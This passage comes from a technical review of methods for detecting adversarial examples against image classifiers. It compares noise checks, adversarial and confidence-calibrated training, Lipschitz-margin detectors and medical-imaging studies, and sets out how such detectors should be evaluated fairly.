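Adversarial training moves the boundary away from clean images, which should reduce false alarms. It can also limit how far past the boundary an attack can go. For example, with a flat boundary, an L2 attack budget of 0.5 and noise with σ = 0.1, an attack on a clean image 0.1 from the boundary can end 0.4 past it, where noise almost never changes the label. If adversarial training has moved the boundary to 0.45 from the image, the attack can end only 0.05 past it. A noisy copy of the attacked image then gets a different label 31% of the time, and at least one of ten copies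 does 97.5% of the time.

But adversarial training moves the boundary farther from some images than from others. Attacks succeed most easily on the images that remain close to the boundary, and can also push these images farthest past it. The hardened network may therefore prevent many attacks that the noise check would have caught, leaving those that the check misses. Overall accuracy would improve, but the true positive rate on successful attacks could fall.

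A failed attack can also make the detector withhold a correct answer. If the boundary is 0.55 from the clean image, an attack of length 0.5 leaves the image 0.05 short of it, with the correct label. Noise changes that label as often as it changes the label after a successful attack that ends 0.05 past the boundary, so the detector is just as likely to flag it. Adversarial training creates another problem for detectors that measure confidence or logits, because it shrinks the gradients and so may shrink the response to noise that they measure.

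The experiments don't settle this. Huang and colleagues trained their classifiers on noise but not on attacks. Roth and colleagues did train networks on attacks, but only to compare their accuracy with that of their own defence, and didn't run the noise test on them. The adversarially trained version of their best CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images and 55.2% of PGD images correctly. The ordinary version, with an added step that replaced the labels of flagged images, reached 96.0% and 92.7%.

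That comparison unfairly favours the noise test. PGD attacked the entire adversarially trained defence, but only the classifier in the noise-test defence. Under the attack that averaged over noise, the corrected accuracy was 56.0%, almost the same as for adversarial training, and the attack by Hosseini and colleagues is even stronger.

McDiarmid-Sterling and Moser (2020), in *Developing and Defeating Adversarial Examples*, raise a different objection to adversarial training. They argue that it may make attacks harder to notice, because a network that resists an attack gives no sign that one has occurred. This is an opinion rather than an experimental result. A noise check could in principle reveal such attacks.

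### Medical images and attacks that stop early

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026) applied a noise check to chest X-rays, brain scans and retinal photographs in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks for Radiological Imaging*. Each classifier classified images as healthy or diseased and gave a single probability. They added Gaussian noise eight times, usually with σ = 0.03, and took the median change in that probability. The detector flagged an image if the median change was more than twice the standard deviation measured on clean images.

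The true positive rate averaged 94.8% and the false positive rate averaged 3.0% across three networks, three datasets and four attacks. The abstract's figure of up to 99.8% accuracy matches the true positive rate for DeepFool on one network and one dataset.

The attacks stopped iterating as soon as the label changed, which made them the easiest kind for a noise check to catch. The resulting images correspond to the one 0.02 past the boundary in the worked example. Attacks that ran for a few more steps would be a harder test. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska say that an adaptive attack is difficult or impossible to build because noise destroys the attack's information, but they didn't try one. Hosseini and colleagues' result is strong evidence against that argument.

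The average was also higher because Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska left out images that the network misclassified before the attack, as well as attacks that failed. When they included all 624 chest X-rays, detection on one network was 86.1%, compared with an average of 99.1% for the same network and dataset in the main results. Leaving out failed attacks is reasonable if the aim is to catch harmful inputs, but 86.1% is closer to the share of all attempted attacks that a hospital would detect.

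They expect the method to do worse against patches, which change a small area of the image completely. McDiarmid-Sterling and Moser had tested noise against a patch on a network that locates people in photographs. The patch reduced the network's average confidence that a person was present from 0.904 to 0.189 on the 32 images used to design it. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 10 intensity levels left confidence almost unchanged at 0.187, so a noise check would have missed the patch. A slight blur restored confidence to 0.817 and left it at 0.904 on unaltered images. McDiarmid-Sterling and Moser suggest detecting patches by this difference in how blurring affects confidence.

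### Noise that is already in the input

The detector's designer chooses the noise in all of these checks, but real inputs also contain noise from cameras and communication links. *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (Yousefi and Debroy, 2026) studies networks split between a small device and a server. The device runs the first layers and sends the results to the server. An attacker or bursts of interference on the link can alter those results on the way.

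Their detector uses a second network trained to reconstruct normal data and treats large reconstruction errors as suspicious, with extra statistics to help it recognize interference. It doesn't add noise or watch for a changed answer. The table shows results for one network at one splitting point, and the AUROC ranges cover five attack strengths.

| Interference | Loss of classification accuracy | AUROC of the detector |
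|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.2 points | 0.82 to 0.86 |
| Severe | 0.6 points | 0.56 to 0.85 |
| Extreme | 8.3 points | 0.47 to 0.69 |

Under extreme interference, detection was close to chance at some attack strengths, but on another network, split at two of its later layers, AUROC stayed above 0.9.

Severe interference hardly affected the classifier but made detection much less reliable. Yousefi and Debroy saw the same problem in a simpler detector without the extra statistics. Its false positive rate rose from 0.4% on clean data to 30.1% on noisy data. A changed-answer check could fail similarly. Noise already in an incoming image may leave the classifier's label correct but move the image closer to the decision boundary, where the noise the detector adds is more likely to change the answer. A threshold set on clean test images would then produce more false alarms in use than it did in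 testing.

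## Rejecting inputs by confidence or margin

The noise checks run the network many times on each input, while a threshold on confidence or margin needs only one run, which already produces both numbers. On an ordinarily trained network, the threshold is useless against a strong attack because the attack makes the network confident in its wrong answers. In the tests of Pang and colleagues, such a network labelled 0.22% of PGD-10 images correctly, and accuracy was 0.18% on the images left after rejecting the least confident answers. Training can make the threshold useful by lowering confidence on attacked images or by limiting the margin an attack can reach.

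### Training for low confidence on attacked images

Standard adversarial training teaches a network to give confident, correct answers within the perturbation budget but sets no target outside it, so the network can make confident errors on slightly larger perturbations. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) instead train the network to become less confident as an attacked image moves away from the original. They expected low confidence to generalize to larger perturbations and other norms more easily than confident, correct answers do.

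One training step runs as follows:

1. The program draws a batch of images and leaves half of them clean.
2. For each image in the other half, an attack searches within the L∞ budget for the change δ that gives any single wrong class the highest probability.
3. The program replaces the label of the attacked image with a mixture of the correct label and equal probabilities for all K classes.
4. It updates the weights to lower the loss on both halves.

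With F_k for the network's probability of class k, the attack and the loss are

δ = argmax_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} max_{k ≠ y} F_k(x + δ)

L(θ) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ J(θ, x + δ, ỹ) + J(θ, x, y) ]

The mixed label ỹ gives the correct class a probability of λ + (1 − λ)/K and every other class (1 − λ)/K, where

λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))^ρ

The exponent ρ sets how quickly the target falls. For ten classes and ρ = 10, a value that Stutz and colleagues use in an illustration, the targets are:

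| Size of the change | Correct class | Each other class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| 0.1ε | 41% | 6.5% |
| 0.25ε | 15% | 9.4% |
| 0.5ε | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| ε | 10% | 10% |

At a budget of 8/255, a change of less than one intensity level already lowers the target to 41%. The target falls this steeply by design, so that confidence is almost flat near the edge of the budget and training does not push the network to raise it again outside.

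A toy problem shows how low-confidence targets can preserve clean accuracy. Suppose the data consist of two points a distance ε apart, with different labels, and 30% of the examples lie at the first point. A permitted attack can then move either point onto the other. Standard adversarial training uses both labels as targets at both points, so the best it can do is predict the majority label everywhere, with a 30% error rate. The method of Stutz and colleagues uses equal probabilities as the target for attacked copies, so only the clean labels favor one class at each point, and the error rate is zero.

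At prediction time, the system rejects any input whose confidence is below a threshold. Stutz and colleagues set the threshold to keep 99% of the clean images that the network classifies correctly. They call this a 99% true positive rate, but in this report's terms it is a false positive rate of at most 1% on those images. They then measure robust error on the images that remain, which differs from both a detection rate and ordinary robust accuracy.

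Stutz and colleagues used adaptive attacks that maximized confidence in a wrong class, which an attacker needs to do to pass the threshold. For each of four norms, they ran seven white-box and black-box attacks, with up to 50 restarts and 5,000 steps, and counted the worst result for each image. They compared their network, which had trained only on L∞ attacks, with one given standard adversarial training. They report that theirs was more robust to larger L∞ changes, attacks in the other three norms, and attacks confined to a frame around the image. It was also more accurate on clean images.

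Pang and colleagues object that the training controls the probability of the true class, while the threshold uses the highest probability of any class. On a misclassified image these belong to different classes, so the confidence compared with the threshold may not follow the intended curve. The training partly addresses this objection, since its attack picks out the most probable wrong class and the target at the edge of the budget caps every class at 10%. But the network may not meet that target on new images.

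### Training for low confidence on noise

Networks can also be confident on images that resemble nothing in their training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, traced this to the structure of ReLU networks, a common type whose output is linear within each of many regions of the input space. An input multiplied by an ever larger factor eventually stays within one region, where the gaps between logits grow in proportion to the factor. With two classes, a gap of 1 gives a confidence of 73% and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%. Pixel values have an upper limit, which restricts this growth, but confidence on images can still be high.

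Their remedy combines noise with an attack. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes two versions. The simpler one penalizes the network's confidence on inputs from outside the training distribution, such as noise images. It needs a great many samples to cover the space, so the stronger version penalizes the highest confidence anywhere in a small neighbourhood of each noise image:

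L(θ) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ J(θ, x, y) + w · E_z [ max_{‖u − z‖ ≤ ε} C(θ, u) ]

Here z is a noise image, w is a weight, and C is a penalty that grows with the network's confidence on the altered noise image u. Unlike in noise augmentation, the noise replaces the photograph instead of being added to it, and the network is trained to have low confidence.

Hein and colleagues report much lower confidence far from the training data, with test error and confidence on ordinary images close to those of standard training. A photograph changed by 8/255 is still close to the training data, where the penalty has little effect, so this doesn't amount to detecting adversarial examples. Stutz and colleagues tested their own method on noise-like images that an attack had altered to raise confidence. They report better robustness on these images too, although their network had never trained on them.

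### Rejecting likely errors instead of attacked images

Pang and colleagues propose that an adversarially trained network reject inputs it is likely to misclassify, whether or not they have been attacked. The designer then has to weigh wrong answers against needless rejections. In *ATRO*, Kato, Cui and Fukuhara (2020) assign a loss of 1 to a wrong label, c to a rejection and 0 to a correct label. Rejecting an input therefore lowers the expected loss when its chance of being misclassified exceeds c. At c = 0.2, a rule that rejects four correct answers for every wrong one gives the same total loss as rejecting nothing.

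Kato and colleagues train a classifier and a separate rejection function against an attacker who tries to raise this total cost. The attacker can do so by getting a wrong label accepted or a good image rejected. A detector's true positive rate does not count good images that are rejected.

Confidence is an imperfect guide to errors. A better guide would be what Pang and colleagues call true confidence, the probability the network gives to the correct class, whichever class it predicts. With 95% of correct answers kept, rejecting by true confidence would raise their adversarially trained network's accuracy under PGD-10 to 88.75%, compared with 57.2% for ordinary confidence. True confidence can't be computed in deployment because it requires the correct label, but the gap shows how much a better rejection score could improve accuracy.

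When ordinary confidence is above one half, true confidence is above one half if the predicted label is right and below one half if it is wrong. The two confidences are equal when the label is right, whereas a wrong label leaves less than half of the probability for the other classes, including the correct one.

Pang and colleagues therefore train a small extra output, A(x), between 0 and 1, to estimate true confidence. It shares most of the classifier's layers and trains with it on attacked images. The rectified confidence is

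R(x) = confidence(x) · A(x)

They prove that R still separates correct labels from wrong ones if A is accurate enough. If A is within ξ/2 of its ideal value and confidence exceeds 1/(2 − ξ), R is above one half for a correct label and below one half for a wrong one.

If ξ = 0.5, the error in A can be at most 0.25 and the confidence must be above 0.67. When the confidence is 0.7 and the label is correct, the ideal A is 1, so the actual A is at least 0.75 and R is at least 0.525. If the label is wrong at the same confidence, the correct class has a probability of at most 0.3, so the ideal A is at most 0.43, the actual A is at most 0.68, and R is at most 0.475.

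The proof holds only where A is this accurate, and an attacker can try to make it inaccurate. If A is no better than a constant guess of one half, ξ is 1 and the required confidence is 100%, so the rule accepts nothing. Whether A stays accurate under attack has to be tested by experiment. Pang and colleagues report that their method improved accuracy on accepted inputs under several attacks, including adaptive ones.

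Older detectors work poorly on adversarially trained networks. Pang and colleagues took an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and applied three detectors that look for unusual patterns in its internal features. The detectors' AUROC was only between 0.46 and 0.66 under PGD with 100 steps, ten restarts and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

### Why a successful attack ends with a small margin

In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use the Lipschitz constant L to derive a limit on the margin of any attacked image. L is a number such that moving the input by a distance d moves the list of class scores by at most L·d, with both distances measured in the L2 norm.

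Let f_k be the score of class k and q the margin. The network assigns the clean image x to class y and the attacked image x′ to another class j. By the definition of the margin,

f_y(x) − f_j(x) ≥ q(x)

f_j(x′) − f_y(x′) ≥ q(x′)

Adding the two lines gives

q(x) + q(x′) ≤ [f_j(x′) − f_j(x)] − [f_y(x′) − f_y(x)]

The right-hand side is the rise in the score of class j minus the rise in the score of class y. The whole list of scores moves by at most Lε. The difference is largest when one score rises and the other falls by the same amount, and it can then be at most √2·Lε. Therefore

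q(x′) ≤ √2·Lε − q(x)

The attacker has to reduce the original margin to zero before creating one for the wrong class. If L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the two margins can add up to at most 0.71. An image with a clean margin of 0.5 can therefore have a margin of at most 0.21 after a successful attack, and an image with a clean margin of 0.8 can't be attacked successfully.

In use, the detector sees one image, z, and doesn't know the margin of any clean original. It knows only that a margin is never negative, which gives the rule

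flag z if q(z) ≤ √2·Lε

With a valid L, this rule flags every successful attack within the budget, whatever method produced it. The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms.

Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on SortNet, a network designed so that L is exactly 1. On CIFAR-10, the false positive rate was 10.5% at ε = 0.1 and 58.5% at ε = 0.5. For comparison, flagging images whose label is guaranteed only within a radius smaller than ε gave a false positive rate of 86% at ε = 0.5. The paper's formula for the radius, q/(√2·L), makes the two rules the same, so the difference must come from how the two detectors calculate the radius or the constant L.

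### Replacing the constant with a trial attack

For ordinary networks, any provable L is far too large to be useful. Zhang and colleagues estimate a local value instead. Their basic detector attacks the incoming image z with ten steps of BIM inside a ball of radius ε, stopping if the label changes. Call the result z′, and let q measure the margin of z's predicted class at both points, so that q(z′) is negative if the label has changed. The local estimate and the rule are

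L′ = (q(z) − q(z′)) / (√2 · max(‖z − z′‖, ε))

flag z if q(z) + q(z′) ≤ √2·L′ε

Because z′ is always within ε of z, the right-hand side of the rule equals q(z) − q(z′). The rule then reduces to q(z′) ≤ 0, so the detector flags an image when its own trial attack changes the label.

The detector flags an input when it finds an image within ε that the network labels differently. Such an image always exists for a successful attack within the budget, because the clean original is at most ε away and has a different label. The detector wrongly flags a clean image when the network isn't robust around it, so the false positive rate is roughly the share of clean images whose labels an attack of size ε can change.

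The centroid detector adds a search in the opposite direction. It takes ten steps from z that increase the margin, and arrives at a point z̃ that Zhang and colleagues call the local centroid. An image close to the decision boundary tends to be far from its centroid. The detector calculates L′ from z̃ and z′ and flags z if

‖z̃ − z‖ ≥ (q(z̃) + q(z′)) / (√2·L′) − ε

Given the same trial attack, this rule flags every image the basic detector flags, and sometimes a few more. On an ordinarily trained VGG16 network at ε = 0.5, the false positive rates were 92.7% for the basic detector and 93.6% for the centroid detector.

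### Certified and observed detection

The estimate L′ can be too small, in which case an alarm is not guaranteed. Zhang and colleagues therefore report how many successful attacks were flagged and also met the conditions for a certificate. On the ordinary VGG16 network at ε = 0.5, the centroid detector flagged 100% of the BIM images, and 78.8% had a certificate proving that they had to be flagged.

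Even the certified share is weaker than SortNet's guarantee. Checking the condition requires the clean original, which a developer has during testing but an operator doesn't have in use, so the operator can't tell which alarms are certified. The share is also measured on the attacks in the test set and can change with a different attack.

Taking the largest L′ from several trial attacks raised the certified share to 100% at ε = 0.5, but it also raised the false positive rate by five percentage points, to about 99%. The certificate is of little use at that rate because the detector rejects nearly every clean image.

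### How adversarial training and noise augmentation change the false alarms

Zhang and colleagues retrained VGG16 in two ways, with L2 PGD attacks at a radius of 0.5 and with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.25. The table gives the centroid detector's false positive rate on CIFAR-10 at four budgets and the range of its true positive rates over successful attacks.

| Training | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | True positive rate |
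|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.6% | 29.9% | 75.8% | 93.6% | 100% (BIM) |
| Adversarial | 4.0% | 7.6% | 20.0% | 32.2% | 99.0–99.6% (PGD) |
| Gaussian noise | 7.2% | 13.8% | 35.4% | 51.5% | 99.5–100% (PGD) |

The first row uses a different test attack from the other two, but this affects only the true positive rates, since false positives come from clean images. Both kinds of training reduced false positives at every budget while the detection rate stayed at or above 99%. Adversarial training helped more, which is consistent with the distances to the nearest error that Ford and colleagues measured. The comparison is uneven, though, because a radius of 0.5 and noise with σ = 0.25 don't represent equal amounts of training.

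Zhang and colleagues tested the two kinds of training separately. Their results are a reason to try both together, but don't show that the gains would add up. Zhang and colleagues also don't report the retrained networks' accuracy on clean images, so we don't know whether the lower false positive rates came with any loss of accuracy.

A false positive rate of 32.2% is still very high. If 1% of 10,000 incoming images were successful attacks, the detector would raise about 100 correct alarms and 3,190 false alarms. At ε = 0.1, the false alarms would fall to about 750, but that perturbation budget is a fifth as large.

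ContraNet, which compares an image with one generated from its predicted label, caught 85% of attacks on the ordinary network at ε = 0.5, with a false positive rate of 9%. If ContraNet remained effective against adaptive attacks, many operators would prefer it to a detector that catches every attack but rejects 93.6% of clean images. On the noise-trained network, a detector based on randomized smoothing caught 95.8% of attacks with a false positive rate of 65%, performing worse than the centroid detector on both measures.

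The method does better on ImageNet, where the images are larger and an L2 change of 0.5 is relatively small. At that budget, the centroid detector had a true positive rate of 99.3% and a false positive rate of 32.8% on ResNet-50, and 99.0% and 15.4% on ViT-B/16. On MNIST at ε = 1, the rates were 100% and 17.5%.

It does much worse against L∞ attacks. On the ordinary VGG16 network, the false positive rate reached 90.5% at a perturbation limit of 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

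### The detector's own adaptive test

Zhang and colleagues also designed an attack to maximize the wrong-class margin within the budget. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.5, it fooled the ordinary VGG16 classifier on 98.5% of images, compared with 78.5% for BIM, but the centroid detector flagged every success. The share with a certificate fell from 78.8% to 30.5%, then rose to 99.0% with the larger estimate of L′. The detector also flagged 93.6% of clean images, which makes its perfect detection rate less impressive.

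The ImageNet test is more informative because its false positive rate is lower. The centroid detector caught between 97.2% and 99.6% of successful adaptive attacks, and at most 0.9% of all attempts both fooled the classifier and escaped detection. With the basic detector, up to 2.8% of all attempts did both.

This attack makes the label harder to change back, but it doesn't directly target the detector's ten-step trial attack. An attacker could look for images whose gradients point the trial attack in the wrong direction, even though the clean original is close enough to reach. Gradient masking, which usually makes a defence look stronger than it is, would then weaken the detector. The trial attack does sometimes fail. On the adversarially trained network at ε = 0.05, the basic detector missed 8% of ordinary PGD attacks. Zhang and colleagues did not run the adaptive attack on either of the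 retrained networks, which are the ones with usable false positive rates at larger budgets.

### Unfamiliar images are a different problem

Adversarial training appears to have the opposite effect in *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026). The paper tests how well 21 detectors recognize images from outside a network's classes, such as handwritten digits shown to a classifier of photographs. It compares 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet in different ways.

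Detection got worse as the budget used in adversarial training grew. AUROC fell from 0.889 at a budget of zero to 0.803 at an L∞ budget of 4/255 and 0.706 at 8/255, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 75.9% to 63.9% and 54.6%. Results varied by about ten points around each AUROC figure, so small differences mean little, but the drop at 8/255 is well outside that range. Confidence-based detectors were among those most sensitive to the loss of accuracy.

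These results don't contradict those of Zhang and colleagues, because the detectors measure different things. The Lipschitz-margin detector tests whether a small change to the input can alter the label. An image of a digit can pass this test because it lies far from every decision boundary of a photograph classifier, even though every label the classifier could give it is wrong.

Krumpl and colleagues observe that adversarial training shrinks the margins between logits, as Shafahi and colleagues had found. Familiar images then get lower confidence, which makes them harder to tell from unfamiliar ones. Zhang and colleagues instead compare the margin with how fast an attack can close it. Adversarial training increases that ratio, so their method raises fewer false alarms.

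Recognizing errors is a separate task from recognizing unfamiliar images. Across the 56 networks, confidence separated correct from incorrect answers with an average AUROC of 0.85. A detector called GRAM, which compares activity in the network's layers with statistics from the training images, scored 0.50 on the same task, no better than guessing. But GRAM separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 0.90, whether or not the network had classified the familiar ones correctly. Confidence separated misclassified familiar images from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only 0.68.

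## Baselines and attack types behind the reported gains

In the tests of Zhang and colleagues, adversarial training and noise augmentation each reduced a detector's false alarms, but no network was trained on both. Measuring what the combination adds takes four networks that differ only in their training. A hypothetical result shows why all four are necessary:

| Training | True positive rate at a 5% false positive rate |
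|---|---|
| Neither | 20% |
| Adversarial only | 50% |
| Noise only | 45% |
| Both | 60% |

The combined network's detection rate is 40 percentage points higher than the ordinary network's, but only 10 points higher than the adversarially trained network's. Those 10 points are the gain from adding noise augmentation to adversarial training. If the separate gains of 30 and 25 points had added up, the combined network would have detected 75% of attacks, so the two kinds of training overlap in this example. A study that reported only the ordinary and combined networks would not show this overlap.

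### What has to stay equal

The four networks need the same architecture and the same original images, because architecture alone accounted for about 20 points of accuracy under FGSM in Dang and colleagues' results.

Equal compute is harder to arrange because an image attacked with seven-step PGD takes about eight passes through the network, while a noisy copy takes one. Every 100 images therefore need about 800 passes for adversarial training, 100 for noise augmentation, and 450 for an even mix. If all the networks get the same number of weight updates, the combined network trains on half as many attacked images as the adversarially trained one. If they get the same compute, the noise-trained network can get eight times as many updates as the adversarially trained one. These two comparisons can give different answers, so researchers should state which one they made.

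Each network also needs its own detection threshold, set on held-out clean images so that all four detectors have the same false positive rate. Adversarial training changes a network's margins and confidences on clean images, so a shared threshold would give each network a different false positive rate.

A detector's true positive rate on successful attacks can be misleading. Suppose that attacks fool one network 90% of the time and its detector catches 80% of those successes. Attacks fool a second network 40% of the time, and its detector catches 60%. The first detector has the higher true positive rate, but 18% of all attacks get through the first system and only 16% get through the second. Systems are better compared by their correct-or-flagged rate, the share of attacks that are either classified correctly or flagged, at a fixed false positive rate.

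A PGD test favours a network trained on PGD over one trained on noise. A fair comparison includes at least one attack that none of the networks were trained on.

### What the main studies compared

The table lists the trainings that each study compared and the attacks it used.

| Study | Dataset | Training compared | Test attacks | Seen in training? | Measure | False positives given? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
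| Zantedeschi and colleagues | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | Neither, adversarial, noise | FGSM, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner | Not by the noise-trained network | Robust accuracy | No detector |
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | Adversarial, with outlier class | FGSM, JSMA | In some tests | Shares recovered and detected | Yes |
| Huang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Neither, noise | Carlini-Wagner, BIM | By the detector, in some tests | True positive rate | Yes |
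| Stutz and colleagues | CIFAR-10 and others | Two kinds of adversarial | Seven attacks, four norms | L∞ only | Error on accepted images | Yes |
| Salman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ImageNet | Noise, both | Any within the radius | Not applicable | Certified accuracy | No detector |
| Lal and colleagues | Retinal photographs | All four | FGSM, DeepFool, speckle noise | Yes, for the full mix | Accuracy | No detector |
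| Lin and colleagues | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | Neither, adversarial (MNIST), both | FGSM, BIM, Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner, and PGD, which resembles BIM | Accuracy, role of flags unclear | No |
| Dang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, both | FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool | PGD only | Accuracy | No detector |
| Zhang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Neither, adversarial, noise | BIM, PGD | PGD, by the adversarially trained network | True positive rate | Yes |

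Four of these studies report false positives, but none of them includes a network trained on both attacks and noise. The studies that did train on both either measured classification or left unclear whether flagging an input counts as a correct answer. Only Lal and colleagues tested all four kinds of network, but they used a different test set for each. Therefore, no study in the table directly measures how much the combination improves detection.

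### Detection and adversarial training in cancer imaging

Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, ran a related four-way comparison without noise. They protected classifiers of CT scans, mammograms and brain MRI scans with a separate detector, with adversarial training, or with both. The test set paired each clean image with a version attacked by BIM at an L∞ budget of 0.004, which is about one intensity level if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The table gives classification accuracy:

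| Images | Neither | Detector only | Adversarial training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 50.6% | 75.6% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Mammogram | 50.2% | 76.4% | 66.6% | 70.4% |
| MRI | 50.0% | 74.1% | 87.9% | 80.0% |

Using both defences was best only for CT. On the other two datasets, the combined system scored between the two single defences.

The scoring rule explains part of this pattern. Joel and colleagues removed the attacked images that the detector caught and counted wrongly flagged clean images as errors. With a perfect detector, the score therefore equals the classifier's accuracy on clean images, which was 75.4% for CT and 76.4% for mammograms. The detector for mammograms was 100% accurate in this test, so the combined score was probably only 70.4% because adversarial training lowered the classifier's accuracy on clean images.

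If detecting an attack counted as a success, a perfect detector would score about 88% on CT, roughly 12 points higher than adversarial training alone. Which of the two defences ranks higher can therefore depend on how success is measured.

Joel and colleagues also compared five detectors, all trained on BIM images. Two were neural networks that took the image as input, and three were simpler classifiers that used features from a network. On mammograms attacked with PGD at a perturbation limit of 0.004, the ResNet detector was 100% accurate and a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, was 67.1% accurate. On MRI scans attacked with FGSM at the same limit, the random forest was 96.5% accurate and ResNet 73.3%. A detector that does better on one dataset and attack may therefore do worse on another.

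Larger attacks were easier to detect. Doubling the BIM budget to 0.008 raised the random forest's accuracy on MRI scans from 70.9% to 97.9%. These accuracies mix true and false positives, and the false positive rate is not reported separately.

### Detectors tested on stronger attacks

Mu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Adversarial Example Detection Algorithm Based on High-Level Feature Differences*, tested a wider range of attacks on ImageNet photographs. They trained their detector only on BIM images with a budget of 4 intensity levels, then tested it on BIM, two momentum-based variants of BIM, and AutoAttack, with budgets of 4, 8 and 16.

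The detector picks a random training image with the same predicted label as the input and compares the two images' features from a late layer of the classifier. An attacked cat image that the classifier labels "dog" should still have some cat features, so it should match a real dog image less well than another dog image would. A small network trained on matching and non-matching pairs decides whether the two images match.

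The table shows detection accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Detector | What it examines | Budget 4 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mu and colleagues | Features compared with those of a training image | 97.0% | 99.0% |
| ESRM | Differences between neighbouring pixels | 98.3% | 98.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from typical features of each class | 73.3% | 72.8% |
| Feature squeezing | Change in prediction after simplifying the image | 59.5% | 48.7% |
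| Detection filter | Change in label after filtering the image | 68.3% | 41.1% |

The detection filter lost 27.17 points, the largest drop for any detector and attack. Its accuracy fell as the attacks got stronger. The filter doesn't train on attacked images, so this wasn't a failure to generalize from BIM.

The test used equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so

accuracy = (true positive rate + 1 − false positive rate) / 2

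An accuracy below 50% means the detector flags clean images more often than attacked ones. For the detection filter at a budget of 16, the difference is about 18 points. Noise checks have the same weakness against attacks that end far past the decision boundary.

The formula also implies that feature squeezing detected few adversarial inputs. Mu and colleagues set its threshold for a 5% false positive rate. If that rate held in the test, feature squeezing's true positive rate under AutoAttack was about 24% at a budget of 4 and 2% at 16.

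The new detector did well on all four attacks, and its lowest accuracy across four classifiers was 89.4%. ESRM was just as accurate on images without added noise. Adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.02 before a BIM attack with a budget of 4 cut ESRM's accuracy from 98.2% to 50.3%, while the new detector's stayed near 98%. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing, and ESRM could have reached it by flagging nearly every clean image or by missing nearly every attack.

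### Telling noise from an attack

Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017), in *When Not to Classify*, tested whether ordinary noise makes an attack harder to recognize. Their detector, which needs no attacked images for training, learns which patterns of activity in the classifier's layers are typical of each class. It flags an image whose activity is unusual for the predicted class but fits another class well.

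On MNIST, they matched the noise to the attack as follows:

1. They trained a classifier on clean images, attacked it with FGSM, and measured the mean and variance of the changes to the pixels.
2. They added Gaussian noise with that mean and variance to the training images, then retrained the classifier and the detector's model of typical activity.
3. They attacked the new classifier, starting from the original test images.
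4. They added matched noise to the unattacked test images and asked the detector to separate these from the attacked ones.

Under this protocol, attacked and unattacked images both differ from the originals by similar amounts, so a detector that reacts to any graininess will fail. For JSMA, which changes few pixels, they added noise to an equal number of randomly chosen pixels. The table gives AUROC with and without the noise:

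| Attack | Detector | Clean images | Noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One layer | 0.992 | 0.870 |
| FGSM | Several layers, weighted by class confusion | 0.989 | 0.955 |
| JSMA | Pairs of features in several layers | 0.989 | 0.933 |
| JSMA | Count of white pixels | 0.947 | 0.906 |

The two FGSM detectors appear equally good on clean images, but their performance differs when noise is added. This suggests that the one-layer detector relied more on the presence of any disturbance at all. The noise hardly affected the retrained classifier, which still labelled at least 97.2% of test images correctly.

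Miller and colleagues also tested detectors when only the test images were noisy, as might happen if a camera deteriorates after training. An earlier detector, which compares an image only with its predicted class, had an AUROC of 0.975 on clean data but 0.783 in this test. When the training images were noisy too, it scored 0.875. A version of the new detector that models one layer in a similar way scored 0.920 and 0.905 in the same two tests. Training on noise may therefore help some detectors more than others, but the two tests used different mixes of images, so small differences in score mean little.

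The protocol's Gaussian noise has the same mean and variance as the attack, but the sizes of individual pixel changes can still be distributed differently, and a detector could learn to recognize that difference. A stricter protocol would shuffle the attack's own changes among the pixels, which would keep their sizes but destroy their coordinated direction.

A four-way comparison of training methods would show what noise training contributes if it reported, for each network, the share of clean, noisy and attacked images that the detector flags at one threshold. For a network trained without adversarial examples or noise augmentation, the detector might flag noisy and attacked images alike. If noise augmentation works as intended, it should lower the share of noisy images flagged without lowering the share of attacked ones.

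### Why MNIST results carry over poorly

Miller and colleagues added noise only to MNIST, because they considered the colour images in CIFAR-10 noisy already. The control is therefore untested on images where attacks are harder to tell from natural variation.

MNIST digits are mostly black and white, so small changes stand out, and rounding the pixel values removes many of those changes. The usual attack budget for MNIST is also about ten times as large as for CIFAR-10. Miller and colleagues could see traces of the FGSM and Carlini-Wagner attacks on digits but not on CIFAR-10 images.

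Some detectors exploit features of digits that photographs of animals and vehicles don't have. A clean digit usually forms one connected white region, while JSMA leaves isolated white pixels. Counting the white regions gave an AUROC of 0.97, better than counting white pixels or using some of the paper's more elaborate detectors.

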